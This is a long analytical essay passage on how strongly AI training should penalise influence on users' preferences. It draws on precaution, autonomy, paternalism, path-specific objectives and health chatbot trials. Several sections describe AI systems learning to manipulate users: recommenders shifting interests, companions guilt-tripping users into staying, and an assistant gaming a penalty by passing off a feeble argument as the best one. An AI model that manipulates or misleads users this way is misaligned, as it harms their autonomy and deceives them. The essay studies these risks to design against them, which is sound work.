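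Manipulation easily meets the conditions of the weak version of the precautionary principle, since a lasting change to someone's values can be both serious and irreversible. Designers therefore shouldn't wait for proof that their system manipulates people before adding a penalty, but this doesn't tell them how strong to make it. A penalty is cost-effective if its benefits justify the legitimate change it blocks, and designers can't judge that without something like a cost ratio.

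Even the stronger versions of the precautionary principle usually exclude far-fetched dangers. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that a threat must be at least minimally plausible to justify precautions. Manipulation passes this test, since experiments have shown that models trained on user feedback can learn to manipulate. Whether it is serious enough to justify precautions varies from case to case.

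One attempt to make the precautionary principle precise uses the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. As Steel summarises it, Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle* (2006) applies this rule only under four conditions: people know nothing about the probabilities, the precaution is certain to prevent a catastrophe, it requires giving up very little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe.

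Manipulation meets these conditions only in part. Designers can learn something about the probabilities by testing a system on volunteers, but they know much less about its effects over decades. No penalty short of a ban is certain to prevent manipulation. Users lose little when the penalty blocks influence that only keeps them scrolling, but they lose a great deal when it blocks a tutor's influence. Few individual manipulations are catastrophes, though a lasting shift in the beliefs of most of a country's voters could be one. The rule therefore covers, at most, features with enormous reach and little value to users, and the precaution in those cases is to remove the feature altogether.

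Steel objects that cases like this are too easy. When a precaution with little downside is certain to prevent a catastrophe, many rules that normally conflict with maximin recommend the same thing, so their agreement gives no guidance for harder cases. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) casts doubt on whether Gardiner's rule captures even the central cases, and looks instead at the varied precautionary practices of navigation. Someone who applied that view to AI systems might recommend small trials and slow releases without deriving them from a single rule.

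Steel also notes that other writers connect precaution with a different rule, minimax regret, under which people choose the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best available option. The two rules can lead to different choices of penalty. Suppose the three invented penalties from before are applied to 10,000 opportunities for influence, with a cost ratio of 20, and the designers don't know whether the base rate of manipulation is 1 per cent or 4 per cent.

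| | Weak penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost at a base rate of 1 per cent | 1,299 | 1,095 | 2,180 |
| Total cost at a base rate of 4 per cent | 4,896 | 2,880 | 2,720 |
| Worst case | 4,896 | 2,880 | 2,720 |
| Largest shortfall from the best choice | 2,176 | 160 | 1,085 |

Maximin selects the strong penalty and minimax regret selects the medium one. Both rules are cautious, but maximin accepts an extra loss of 1,085 at the lower base rate to avoid one of 160 at the higher rate. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) shows how to support a compromise that gives worst cases extra weight without ignoring other cases. In this example, precaution can justify the strong penalty only if designers are so averse to the worst case that they give the higher base rate more than about 87 per cent of the weight.

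### Removing the incentive to influence people

All of this assumes that designers penalise influence. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try instead to remove the system's incentive to influence people. They call part of the world "delicate state" if good outcomes there are hard to define and deliberate interference can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Few people would trust an AI company to decide which beliefs its users should have, so Farquhar and colleagues want the system to have no incentive to change them.

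Write $a$ for the system's action, $\bar{a}$ for a default action, and $Z_a$ for the preferences a person would have after action $a$. Ordinary training rewards the system according to $U(a, Z_a)$, where the action can raise the score directly or by changing the person's preferences. The path-specific objective uses

$$U(a, Z_{\bar{a}}).$$

The system still gets credit for the direct effects of its action, but the designers calculate the score as if the person's preferences had developed under the default, so changing those preferences adds nothing to the score.

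Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. The path-specific agent plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so pushing adds no reward in its plan and it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, it updates its plan and takes the short path.

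A penalty of 11 for pushing would also work here, because the designers know how much the agent would gain by pushing. The path-specific method is meant for cases where they can't specify a suitable penalty. It resembles Carroll and colleagues' 2022 penalty at a total strength of one, where only the baseline preferences count.

The method leaves unintended influence in place. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. They treated these interests as delicate, but allowed the system to win users' loyalty through good recommendations. The path-specific systems still changed users' interests, though more slowly than the ordinary one and without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate recommender caused more because it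 kept showing users the topics they already liked.

Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if preferences are also "stable", meaning that actions with some other aim are unlikely to harm them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions. But they also warn that if the content that best matches a user's current outlook also radicalises people, a system with no incentive to radicalise anyone will still do so by recommending that content. Proving that preferences are stable is an open problem, though one bad case is enough to show that they aren't.

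Designers also have to choose the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a policy the designers trust, assuming a rule for how preferences normally develop, or holding preferences at their present state. Experiments on real people can't generally establish what would have happened over many steps, so the calculation depends on a simulation or further assumptions. Designers must also decide what counts as delicate. If they include a student's beliefs about history, an AI history tutor gets no reward for correcting them.

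### Eight training objectives compared

A thought experiment that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows another way a system can change someone without gaining from the change. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start, but he will hate being a poet once he becomes one. If the assistant works for the preferences he would have had without it, it pushes him into poetry, because without it he would still want to be a poet. It keeps encouraging him even though he now rates his life at -10 per step.

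Derek is one of five examples that Carroll and colleagues use to compare eight training objectives. The others are Bob and the conspiracy theories, Diana and her AI trainer, a recommender that can show clickbait, and the man a system can frighten into drinking more water. The objectives differ mainly in which version of the person evaluates the system's actions.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Behaviour that the paper marks as undesirable |
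|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist; pushes Derek into poetry |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Pushes Derek into poetry; shows clickbait |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's as they would have been without the system | Pushes Derek into poetry; shows clickbait |
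| Myopic reward | The person's now, with no planning ahead | Pushes Derek into poetry; shows clickbait; frightens the man about dehydration |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers choose | Depends on the choice: the ambitious Derek's preferences push him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter their course | None |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that the system could bring about | None, though one result is hard to assess |

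The two most cautious objectives score best, but the comparison gives little evidence of how much good influence they would block. Carroll and colleagues warn that the scores are their own judgements. They also chose simple examples to prove that each objective can fail, not to represent what AI systems normally do. Several of the examples offer only influence that most people would reject, so doing nothing looks good. Examples of beneficial influence, such as piano lessons, would have favoured different objectives.

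Constrained real-time reward amounts to a ban on influence, since it permits only policies $\pi$ that meet the condition

$$P(\text{course of preferences} \mid \pi) = P(\text{course of preferences} \mid \text{inaction}).$$

The probability that a person's preferences change must be exactly the same with the assistant as without it. If Alice had a 3 per cent chance of coming to enjoy vegetables unaided, the assistant must leave it at 3 per cent. Even an honest answer to a question about nutrition could break this rule, which is why only inaction passes in most of the examples.

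ParetoUD is the softer, unanimous rule. It compares expected rewards, $EU_\theta$, by the standards of every reachable version $\theta$ of the person, meaning every version that some policy could bring about:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\text{inaction}) \quad \text{for every reachable version } \theta.$$

The "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability". The "Pareto" part means that, among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for any version of the person without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both of them, and the undecided Taylor, think that staying undecided would be worst. ParetoUD therefore lets the system encourage either career, whereas a rule against any departure from the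 natural course would leave Taylor undecided.

Under this rule, each version of the person only compares the policy with inaction by their own standards. Designers therefore never have to weigh one version's gains against another's losses, which is an important advantage over the cost ratio.

In return, every version of a person gets a veto. Tired Diana vetoes the nudges because she rates each one 110 worse than inaction. Energised Diana rates each step of inaction at -100, but she can't veto it because inaction is the rule's baseline for judging every other option. ParetoUD protects people from a system that makes things worse than they would have been, but not from a situation that was already bad.

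ParetoUD's veto can also become more restrictive as systems get better at influencing people. If a system could turn a patient into someone who rejects all medicine, that version of the patient is reachable and can veto medical help, even if the system never plans to make that change.

### When blocking people's chances to change also does harm

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of strong precaution, argues that it forbids every option, including the precaution itself. He says people overlook this because they tend to fixate on one danger at a time. For example, a therapy chatbot might manipulate a depressed user, but if designers block its influence, the user might get no help. Both harms are plausible and serious, so strong precaution would forbid both allowing the influence and blocking it.

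Steel considers several replies and finds most of them inadequate. One is to act only on dangers that meet a minimum standard of evidence. This doesn't help when the precaution's own harms also meet that standard, as they could in the chatbot's case. Another is to judge a precaution only against the danger it is meant to prevent, as when a surgeon prescribes antibiotics to prevent an infection without counting the risk of breeding resistant bacteria. Steel sees no good reason to ignore that risk. A safety team would make the same mistake if it counted manipulations but not the lessons its penalty blocked.

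Some defenders of precaution argue that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. Steel answers that this can't justify regulation, because a government also acts when it restricts something, and the restriction may do harm. His answer has less force against a company setting a penalty for its own system. The company harms Alice if the system manipulates her, but it usually only fails to help her if the system doesn't teach her to cook. So the company has some reason to favour a strong penalty even when the two losses are equally large. That reason is weaker if Alice already depends on the assistant. If a government imposes the penalty, Steel's answer applies in full.

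Steel thinks the best reply involves proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the risk it addresses. A ban is only one of many possible precautions. He adds that proportionality needs further development, because even a moderate precaution can do enough harm to count as a hazard itself.

One way to develop the precautionary case is to hold the penalty to the same standard as the influence it blocks. If designers think a 5 per cent chance of lasting harm is enough to block an influence, they should also ask whether blocking it has a 5 per cent chance of causing lasting harm. For a shopping assistant the answer is probably no, so a strong penalty passes the test. For a therapy chatbot the answer may be yes, and the designers would have to look for a less harmful precaution, such as having a human therapist review the chatbot's advice. If every option fails the test, they have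 to compare the harms directly, which requires a cost ratio after all.

Another objection is that a strong penalty protects a baseline that advertisers, other recommenders and the people around someone have already shaped. If years of targeted advertising have left a man on the way to a gambling problem, an assistant that helps him resist is moving him away from his baseline. The penalty therefore discourages that help and preserves the effect of the advertising. Widespread use of AI makes the baseline harder to define, because the realistic alternative to one company's assistant may be another company's.

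Defenders of the penalty can reply that the baseline only needs to separate what this system adds from the other influences on the person, so that its designers answer only for the system's effects. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice and conclude that designers should be especially cautious where it is hardest. This caution is reasonable if the main danger is a powerful system steering people unnoticed. It helps the gambler much less, since advertisers will still influence him if the system does nothing.

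Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers reconsider building a system that has no clearly good actions. This answers Sunstein only where people would lose little by doing without the system, as with a feed whose main purpose is to keep them scrolling. People who would have used an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot lose something if nobody builds it. In *Precaution and fairness*, Stabell and Steel (2018) propose sharing the costs of environmental precautions according to what each party deserves, its rights and its ability to pay. By the same reasoning, a company that withdrew a therapy chatbot as a precaution might owe its users help in finding a human therapist.

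## What user autonomy requires

The argument from autonomy starts with people's own choices, whereas the precautionary case compares harms. Autonomy is a person's capacity to make decisions for reasons they endorse as their own. Respect for autonomy supports a strong penalty on manipulation, because manipulation interferes with that capacity. But it also supports a weak penalty, because a company that trains its system to withhold arguments and help is deciding for adults what may change their minds.

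### Manipulation as a wrong to autonomy

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what affected their choice. On this account, an obvious guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at manipulation, since the target can take the pressure into account like any other fact.

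Susser and colleagues divide autonomy into competency and authenticity. People are competent if they can think a choice through, form an intention and act on it. Their choices are authentic if they would endorse their motives on reflection, though nobody has to reflect on every purchase. Manipulation can damage both. A countdown clock on a shopping site hurries people into deciding before they have thought the choice through. An advertisement for a psychiatrist that reaches people only at the hours when they feel most depressed influences them in a way they can't see, so they have no chance to endorse or reject that influence.

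Manipulation harms a person's autonomy whether or not the outcome is good. Susser and colleagues imagine someone whose lifelong bad habit suddenly disappears. He would be glad, but he might also be confused and suspicious about the cause. They argue that even a well-meaning manipulator who gets people to eat better and exercise more leaves them similarly unable to understand their own behaviour. A large enough benefit, such as saving a life, can justify the harm, but they expect such cases to be rare.

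Robert Noggle's entry on manipulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes a case that challenges this account. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, so Irving manipulates her into staying away. He seems to have supported her autonomy, yet an honest way of doing so would have been better. A defender of the autonomy account can say that Irving undermined her autonomy briefly but strengthened it overall, which explains both reactions.

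The philosopher Sarah Buss raises a more serious challenge, which Noggle also discusses. She argues that manipulators usually need their targets to make a choice, so they don't take the choice away. She adds that a rational person wouldn't refuse all manipulation, since courtship often involves a good deal of it. One reply is that false beliefs make people worse at reaching their chosen goals, even when they still make their own choices. This reply works better for lies than for charm, because a charming person may hide nothing relevant.

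If manipulation is wrong because of the method used, a baseline penalty can miss it. For example, if the baseline is a cult member's initial preferences, a chatbot that tricks him out of his doubts incurs no penalty.

### The case against protecting adults from persuasion

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that society may force an adult to do something only to prevent harm to others, never just for the adult's own good. But he thought it right to reason with a man who was ruining his health, to persuade him and even to plead with him. A penalty that discourages an assistant from arguing with its users therefore removes the kind of help that Mill preferred over coercion.

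In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin finds two arguments against paternalism in Mill. The first is that people know their own circumstances better than anyone else and care more about them, so outsiders who interfere will usually get it wrong. Dworkin thinks this supports only a presumption against interference, since outsiders are sometimes right. It counts against designers who set one baseline for millions of strangers. The second argument is that being able to choose is valuable whether or not the choice is wise, and that forcing people to do what is good for them denies their standing as independent agents. This would apply even if the designers knew every user well.

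A penalty can be paternalistic even if it doesn't force anyone to do anything. Dworkin's *Paternalism* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts an act or omission as paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only for their own good. Withholding information that someone has a right to have can count as interference. A chatbot that leaves out a drug's side effects to avoid changing a patient's wishes could meet all three conditions. An app that never urges its users to take up running probably wouldn't, because nobody has a right to an app's encouragement. A company that penalises persuasion merely to avoid lawsuits isn't paternalistic by this definition, although its users lose just as much. The anti-paternalist objection is therefore strongest when a system withholds something that a user has asked for.

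Most anti-paternalists have no reason to object to a penalty on covert influence. Mill allowed people to stop a man from walking onto a damaged bridge if they couldn't warn him, because he might not know about the danger. "Soft" paternalism permits this kind of interference to make sure a person is acting knowingly and voluntarily. Manipulation makes people's choices less knowing, so preventing it protects their choices instead of overriding them. The dispute is over how much open influence the same penalty blocks.

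### Three requests for influence

Suppose a smoker knows the risks and wants to stop but lacks the willpower, so he asks his AI assistant to push him. Dworkin sees no theoretical problem in such a case, even with coercion, because the coercion would help the man achieve his own goal.

A baseline penalty would still deter the assistant. Suppose that a smoke-free day is worth 10 points by the preferences he would have after quitting and -10 by the preferences he would have had without help. A day of smoking is worth 4 by his present preferences. Under the penalty that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022, with a total strength of $\nu$, the assistant does better by helping him quit only if

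$$10 - 20\nu > 4, \quad \text{or} \quad \nu < 0.3.$$

The total strength in their simulation was two thirds, which would leave him smoking.

Respect for his autonomy is a reason to help him, but it doesn't justify every method. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation notes that graphic pictures of what smoking does aren't obviously manipulative, even if the viewer learns nothing new from them. A false warning that a scan had found a tumour would be manipulative, and a request to be pushed doesn't obviously authorise it. As with Tonya, it would be better to find an honest way to help.

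A religious woman asks an AI assistant for the best case against her faith. Without the assistant she would probably go on believing, so a baseline penalty penalises the assistant if its arguments persuade her but not if they fail. The easiest way to avoid the penalty is to give her a feeble argument and present it as the best available. The penalty is meant to prevent manipulation, but it would train the assistant to manipulate her by misleading her about the state of the debate, and she would be left with a bad reason for keeping her faith.

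Respecting the woman's autonomy means not penalising a change of belief that comes from arguments she can examine for herself. Mill thought that anyone who silences an opinion assumes their own infallibility. A company could do something similar without having an opinion about religion, by training a system to protect whatever its users already believe. However, the woman's request doesn't mean that she wants to lose her faith. She has agreed only to a method, whereas the smoker chose an outcome and left the method open. The assistant should therefore present the arguments and any good replies accurately, and shouldn't treat her loss of faith as a success.

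The third request comes from a lonely man who wants an AI companion that makes him want to stay. The effect of a baseline penalty depends on which preferences the designers measure. If they track how much he enjoys the companion's conversation, his growing attachment is a departure from the baseline. The penalty then accumulates for as long as he remains attached, which could block the comfort he gets from the companion. But if he was lonely enough to enjoy the conversations from the first day, the measured distance from the baseline stays near zero, and the penalty could miss his isolation if he gradually stops ringing his friends.

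Autonomy gives him a claim to the companion. If Buss is right about love, people can reasonably want someone to charm them. Noggle also reports Patricia Greenspan's suggestion that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, and this man set the terms himself. But he has asked for something that could weaken his ability to leave. Mill would not let a man sell himself into slavery, and Dworkin draws from this the narrow principle that interference is justified to preserve a person's wider freedom in future.

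Using a companion app is very different from slavery. Dworkin is mainly concerned with decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and hard to reverse, and he points out that chess can also take up a lot of time and be difficult to give up. A companion that the man enjoys in the evenings is more like chess. But if it learns to make him feel guilty for logging off, or to belittle his friends, it undermines his ability to reconsider using it. Designers who care about his autonomy would let the companion be warm but penalise those tactics, even though he asked for something that would make him want to stay.

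### Why earlier values can't settle every change

People sometimes want to become someone who values different things. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes a person's core preferences and they can't know what it is like until they have had it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the second condition with her example of durian, a fruit whose taste nobody can learn from descriptions of its smell. Her main example of both conditions is parenthood. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) notes that some people who loved parties come to prefer a quiet life after having children, and that no parenting book could have told them what it would be like.

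A penalty with a fixed baseline scores a user's later life by their earlier values. If an assistant helped a couple who loved parties decide to adopt, it would lose points for every evening they then spent contentedly at home. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, ask whether rational decisions should rest only on the preferences people have beforehand. Using a fixed baseline presupposes that they should, without giving a reason.

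Agnes Callard describes a more gradual kind of change in *Aspiration* (2018). A student takes a music appreciation class because she suspects there is something in the music she can't yet hear. She would rather listen to something else, but she regards her present tastes as the problem. An assistant that used those tastes as its baseline would steer her away from the class.

Some philosophers reply that people can know a good deal about such changes in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Harman's argument that raising a much younger sibling gives someone evidence of what parenthood is like, and Kind's view that someone with a good imagination can use the experience of babysitting to imagine being a parent. Paul answers that someone with enough similar experience may already have gone through the transformation. Gaining or losing a sense is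 a harder case for her critics, because most people have no experience like it.

Statistics about other people are less useful than they seem. In an example the encyclopedia takes from Moss, half of all mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who declined an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know which group she will be in can't simply assume she has a 50 per cent chance of describing it that way. An assistant could be making the same mistake when it reassures a user that most people are glad they made a change.

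The argument from growth also makes it hard to replace the baseline with consent. If people can't judge a change from their earlier values, their earlier agreement does little to justify it either. Dworkin quotes Mill's exception to the rule that individuals know their own interests best: "the uncultivated cannot be competent judges of cultivation". A designer who accepted this exception could use it to justify pushing opera on people who never asked for it.

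Designers also can't rely on what people think afterwards. Dworkin describes parents as betting that their children will eventually see the point of the rules. But a company that can shape what its users later think can get their approval whether or not its influence was justified.

Callard's student is in a better position, because she starts the change herself, does the work and can stop after any lesson. This favours assistants that help with changes a user has already begun, in small steps the user can reconsider. But small steps aren't a complete safeguard. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on transformative experience notes that love changes people through a smile, then coffee, then dinner, none of which is transformative by itself. The lonely man could agree to every conversation and still end up with a life he would never have agreed to at the start. He needs chances to look back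 over several months, as well as to decline any one chat.

### Using consent to relax the penalty

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) criticises Carroll and colleagues' 2022 penalty and the path-specific method for ignoring which changes users want. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, as when someone enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so he would welcome a recommender that gave him a taste for them. Ashton and Franklin argue that designers have to learn people's meta-preferences because they can't separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones by studying causes alone.

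If Diana, the tired woman on her sofa, wishes she enjoyed exercise and Bob, the potential conspiracy theorist, has no wish to believe in conspiracies, their meta-preferences distinguish two cases that no penalty strength could separate. Ashton and Franklin also expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, a nearby burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy.

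A welcome change isn't always legitimate. A lonely recruit may welcome a cult's influence even though the cult is deceiving him. Conversely, a shopkeeper may not want to believe her business is failing, but she has no good reason to object if an assistant shows her the accounts. Ashton and Franklin partly allow for this by including preferences about how a change happens. People generally like changing through their own learning and dislike having someone else change them without permission. Designers would still need to examine the system's methods, because people can be wrong about how it is influencing them.

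The simplest way to act on a user's request is to lower the penalty strength for that user. This is too broad. Reducing the strength to 0.2 would let the assistant help the smoker quit, but it would also make changing his politics cheaper. Designers could instead use the course of preferences he asked for, $u^{\text{ask}}$, as the baseline:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{T}u_t\right] - \nu D(u, u^{\text{ask}}).$$

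A smoke-free day would then add nothing to the distance at any strength, and unrequested changes would still cost as much as before.

However, this would penalise the assistant whenever it fails to change him. If smoking is worth -10 to the man he wants to become and 4 to him now, each day of smoking adds 14 to the distance, so the assistant has a reason to use any method that works. Penalising only the smaller of the distances from $u^{\text{ask}}$ and from his original baseline would avoid this. The assistant could then help him quit or leave him alone without a penalty. His permission would also need to cover methods, perhaps allowing reminders and frank medical facts but not guilt or invented test results.

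Designers could let users adjust such permissions topic by topic. The religious woman might allow arguments about her faith but not about her marriage. Ashton and Franklin compare advance consent to film ratings, which tell viewers what a film contains before they watch it, though not how it will affect them. They also suggest that a recommender could let users see and correct the tastes it has inferred for them, such as a love of 1970s musicals.

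Advance requests can conflict with the right to withdraw. Odysseus told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him, because he knew what the Sirens' song would do to him. Dworkin thinks the crew may refuse even if he says he has changed his mind, since that is the change he wanted to guard against. The smoker who tells his assistant at midnight to stop nagging is in a similar position, but he might also have decided, after a bereavement, that this is the wrong month to quit.

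A short delay can often work whether or not a change of mind is genuine. Dworkin favours a waiting period over an absolute ban for some decisions that people make in great fear or depression, and compares it with the waiting period before a divorce. Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse any later request for fast food, could have it refuse tonight but drop the restriction tomorrow if she still wants it to. If her change of mind is genuine, she goes without fast food for one night. Designers shouldn't put the same delay on leaving the companion app, because it would give the companion another day to talk the lonely man into staying.

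### When consent misleads

If consent lifts the penalty, a system that can influence whether the user consents has a strong incentive to do so. At a strength of two thirds, the original penalty for helping the smoker quit is about 13.3 points a day, or nearly 4,900 over a year, and his agreement would remove all of it. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender might change people's meta-preferences and then obey them, but they leave open how easy this would be.

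Designers can keep the system from influencing the user's consent by writing the consent questions themselves and asking them before the system has had much influence. They can also use the path-specific method, treating the user's consent as delicate state, so that the system gains nothing by changing the answers. Susser and colleagues argue that people need to know who is trying to influence them, by what methods and why, so a bare notice isn't enough. Such a notice also wouldn't fix consent that another company's system had already shaped.

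Adaptive preferences are harder to deal with because they can arise without manipulation. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster illustrates them with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water who had apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme raised the subject. If an assistant waited for such women to ask for change, they might never ask. A baseline penalty would be worse, since it would penalise the assistant for raising the subject as the programme did.

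The lonely man may have adapted too, if years of rejection have convinced him that friends aren't worth the trouble. Still, letting designers decide which preferences are adaptive is risky. Noggle's entry mentions Sarah Skwire's complaint that the economists Akerlof and Shiller called some marketing practices manipulative because they considered the resulting choices too irrational to explain otherwise. Experts could use that reasoning to dismiss any choice they dislike, and people with the least power would probably suffer most.

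Elster contrasts adaptation, which happens without people noticing, with deliberately shaping one's own character. An assistant can help someone move from the first to the second without choosing the result. It could tell the man about a local walking group and ask whether he would still prefer to be alone if meeting people were easier. Dworkin doesn't regard requirements to provide accurate information as paternalism. By the same reasoning, the penalty should let an assistant mention options a user hasn't asked about, as long as it does so openly and accepts a refusal.

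Most users may never open the settings, just as people tend to keep whichever option is already ticked on an organ donor form. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 users would like an assistant to push them towards their goals and 700 would not, and that only 10 per cent of those with the wrong setting change it. If the default is off, 270 people miss help they would have liked. If it is on, 630 people get pressure they don't want. Leaving it off by default does less harm if unwanted pressure is at least 43 per cent as bad as missing the help.

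Designers have to choose some default, but that doesn't excuse every choice. Noggle makes a similar point about nudges. A man on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into people, but he still has no right to shove a rival for a job out of the door. Asking users for their choice the first time an important kind of influence comes up would reduce both errors. People would learn to click through frequent prompts, so it makes sense to save them for lasting changes and for influence that earns the company money.

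### How far autonomy fixes the penalty strength

User autonomy is a better guide to what designers should penalise than to how much. It supports a heavy penalty for covert tactics that exploit people's weaknesses, even when the results are good, and no penalty for persuading an adult with arguments she asked for. Requested changes fall between these cases, and the penalty for them should depend on whether the system keeps to the methods the user agreed to and leaves the user able to stop. A single penalty on distance from a baseline can't meet these requirements, however strong or weak it is.

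Dworkin adapts a maxim from criminal law, writing that it is better for two people to ruin themselves than for one to lose their liberty unjustly. If a missed manipulation counted as someone ruining themselves and a blocked legitimate change as an unjust loss of liberty, the first would be at most half as bad as the second, so the cost ratio would be at most one half. Designers would then block an influence only if it were more than two thirds likely to be manipulation, compared with a threshold of 4.8 per cent at a ratio of 20.

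But someone manipulated by a system hasn't ruined himself in Dworkin's sense, because the system interfered with his decision. Dworkin's maxim suits a lonely man who knowingly spends too many evenings with a companion he enjoys, but not if the companion has learned to frighten him out of leaving. When designers can't tell which is happening, a mistake either way could reduce his autonomy, and neither Dworkin's maxim nor Susser and colleagues' account provides a way to weigh one loss against the other.

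Dworkin's other principle is more useful here. He says that authorities who can achieve their aim without restricting liberty must do so, even at great expense. A company that could protect its users by disclosing its methods, asking for their consent and letting them leave easily shouldn't use a stronger penalty just because it is cheaper.

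## Whether health, politics and commerce need different penalties

Designers could set a different penalty strength for each kind of use, because the harm from missing manipulation or blocking legitimate change depends on the use. A missed manipulation might lead a shopper to waste the price of a fitness tracker, or it might lead to a patient's death. A blocked legitimate change might leave one person with a slightly worse tracker and another with untreated depression. A strength that suits shopping advice could therefore be wrong for medical advice or for arguments about an election.

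The right penalty depends only on the ratio between the harm of manipulation and the harm of withheld help, so high stakes alone don't justify a stronger one. Someone who wants a stronger penalty for health than for shopping has to show that, from shopping to health, the harm of manipulation increases by a larger factor than the harm of withheld help.

The right penalty also depends on how much the system gains from manipulating users. An assistant that earns a commission on every sale may need a heavier penalty than a free reading tutor, even if designers consider manipulation equally bad in both.

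### Vulnerable patients and withheld help

When a health assistant manipulates someone, the patient usually bears the harm, and many of the people who use these assistants are already unwell. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) describes a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, of whom 34 per cent had used a chatbot for mental health support. Those who had used one in the past month were 2.2 times as likely as the others to have clinically significant symptoms of depression, but no more likely to have turned to a professional. The survey can't show whether chatbots worsen depression or depressed people seek them out, but a company can't assume that a clinician is monitoring these users.

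*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a 2026 review of press reports, found at least three suicides or suicide attempts in which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had played a part. Media accounts can't establish the cause or show how common such cases are. One worry in the review is that AI companions may reinforce a user's darkest thoughts instead of challenging them. A stronger baseline penalty might make this worse, because talking someone out of existing suicidal thoughts would count as a departure from their baseline.

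A strong penalty also harms people whom an assistant would have helped to stop smoking, exercise or get vaccinated. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured such a benefit among 2,671 parents of middle school girls in China. The researchers randomly assigned 180 school classes to usual care or to two weeks' access to a chatbot that answered questions about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancer. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and drew on a database that public health experts had checked. Parents could question an "expert", which gave detailed answers with references, or a warmer "nurse".

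After two weeks, 7.1 per cent of the chatbot group had booked a vaccination for their daughters or had them vaccinated, compared with 1.8 per cent of the control group, a difference of about one family in 19. Most had only booked. In the chatbot group, 1.3 per cent of the daughters had received the vaccine, compared with 0.1 per cent in the control group. Of the parents with the chatbot, 49.1 per cent consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6 per cent of the control group. Coordinators sent the parents with the chatbot the link every four days, so the reminders may account for some of the effect.

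The chatbot improved parents' knowledge by 0.7 points out of 10 but did not significantly change their stated willingness to vaccinate. Designers who measured stated willingness would therefore find almost nothing to penalise. If they instead inferred preferences from behaviour, as Carroll and colleagues did in 2022, they would count the extra bookings as a departure from the baseline and penalise the same helpful conversations.

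How much harm a penalty does by blocking persuasion depends on what other help is available. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom to a three-minute chat with GPT-4o, government health materials or nothing. They told the chatbot to encourage vaccination and gave it each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. The better of two chatbot versions raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.48 standard deviations, compared with 0.53 for the government materials. After 45 days, the materials still had a modest effect but the chatbots had none, and neither led parents to report more vaccinations. A penalty that stopped this chatbot from persuading parents would therefore have done them little harm, provided they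 received the government materials instead.

The evidence on mental health is mixed too. Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* describes a trial that assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders to a chatbot called Therabot or to a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports significant improvements in symptoms. The comparison with a waiting list suggests what patients would lose if a penalty left them with no help, but not what they would lose if they saw a therapist instead. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, reports that a health chatbot did not help people who were pregnant or had recently given birth.

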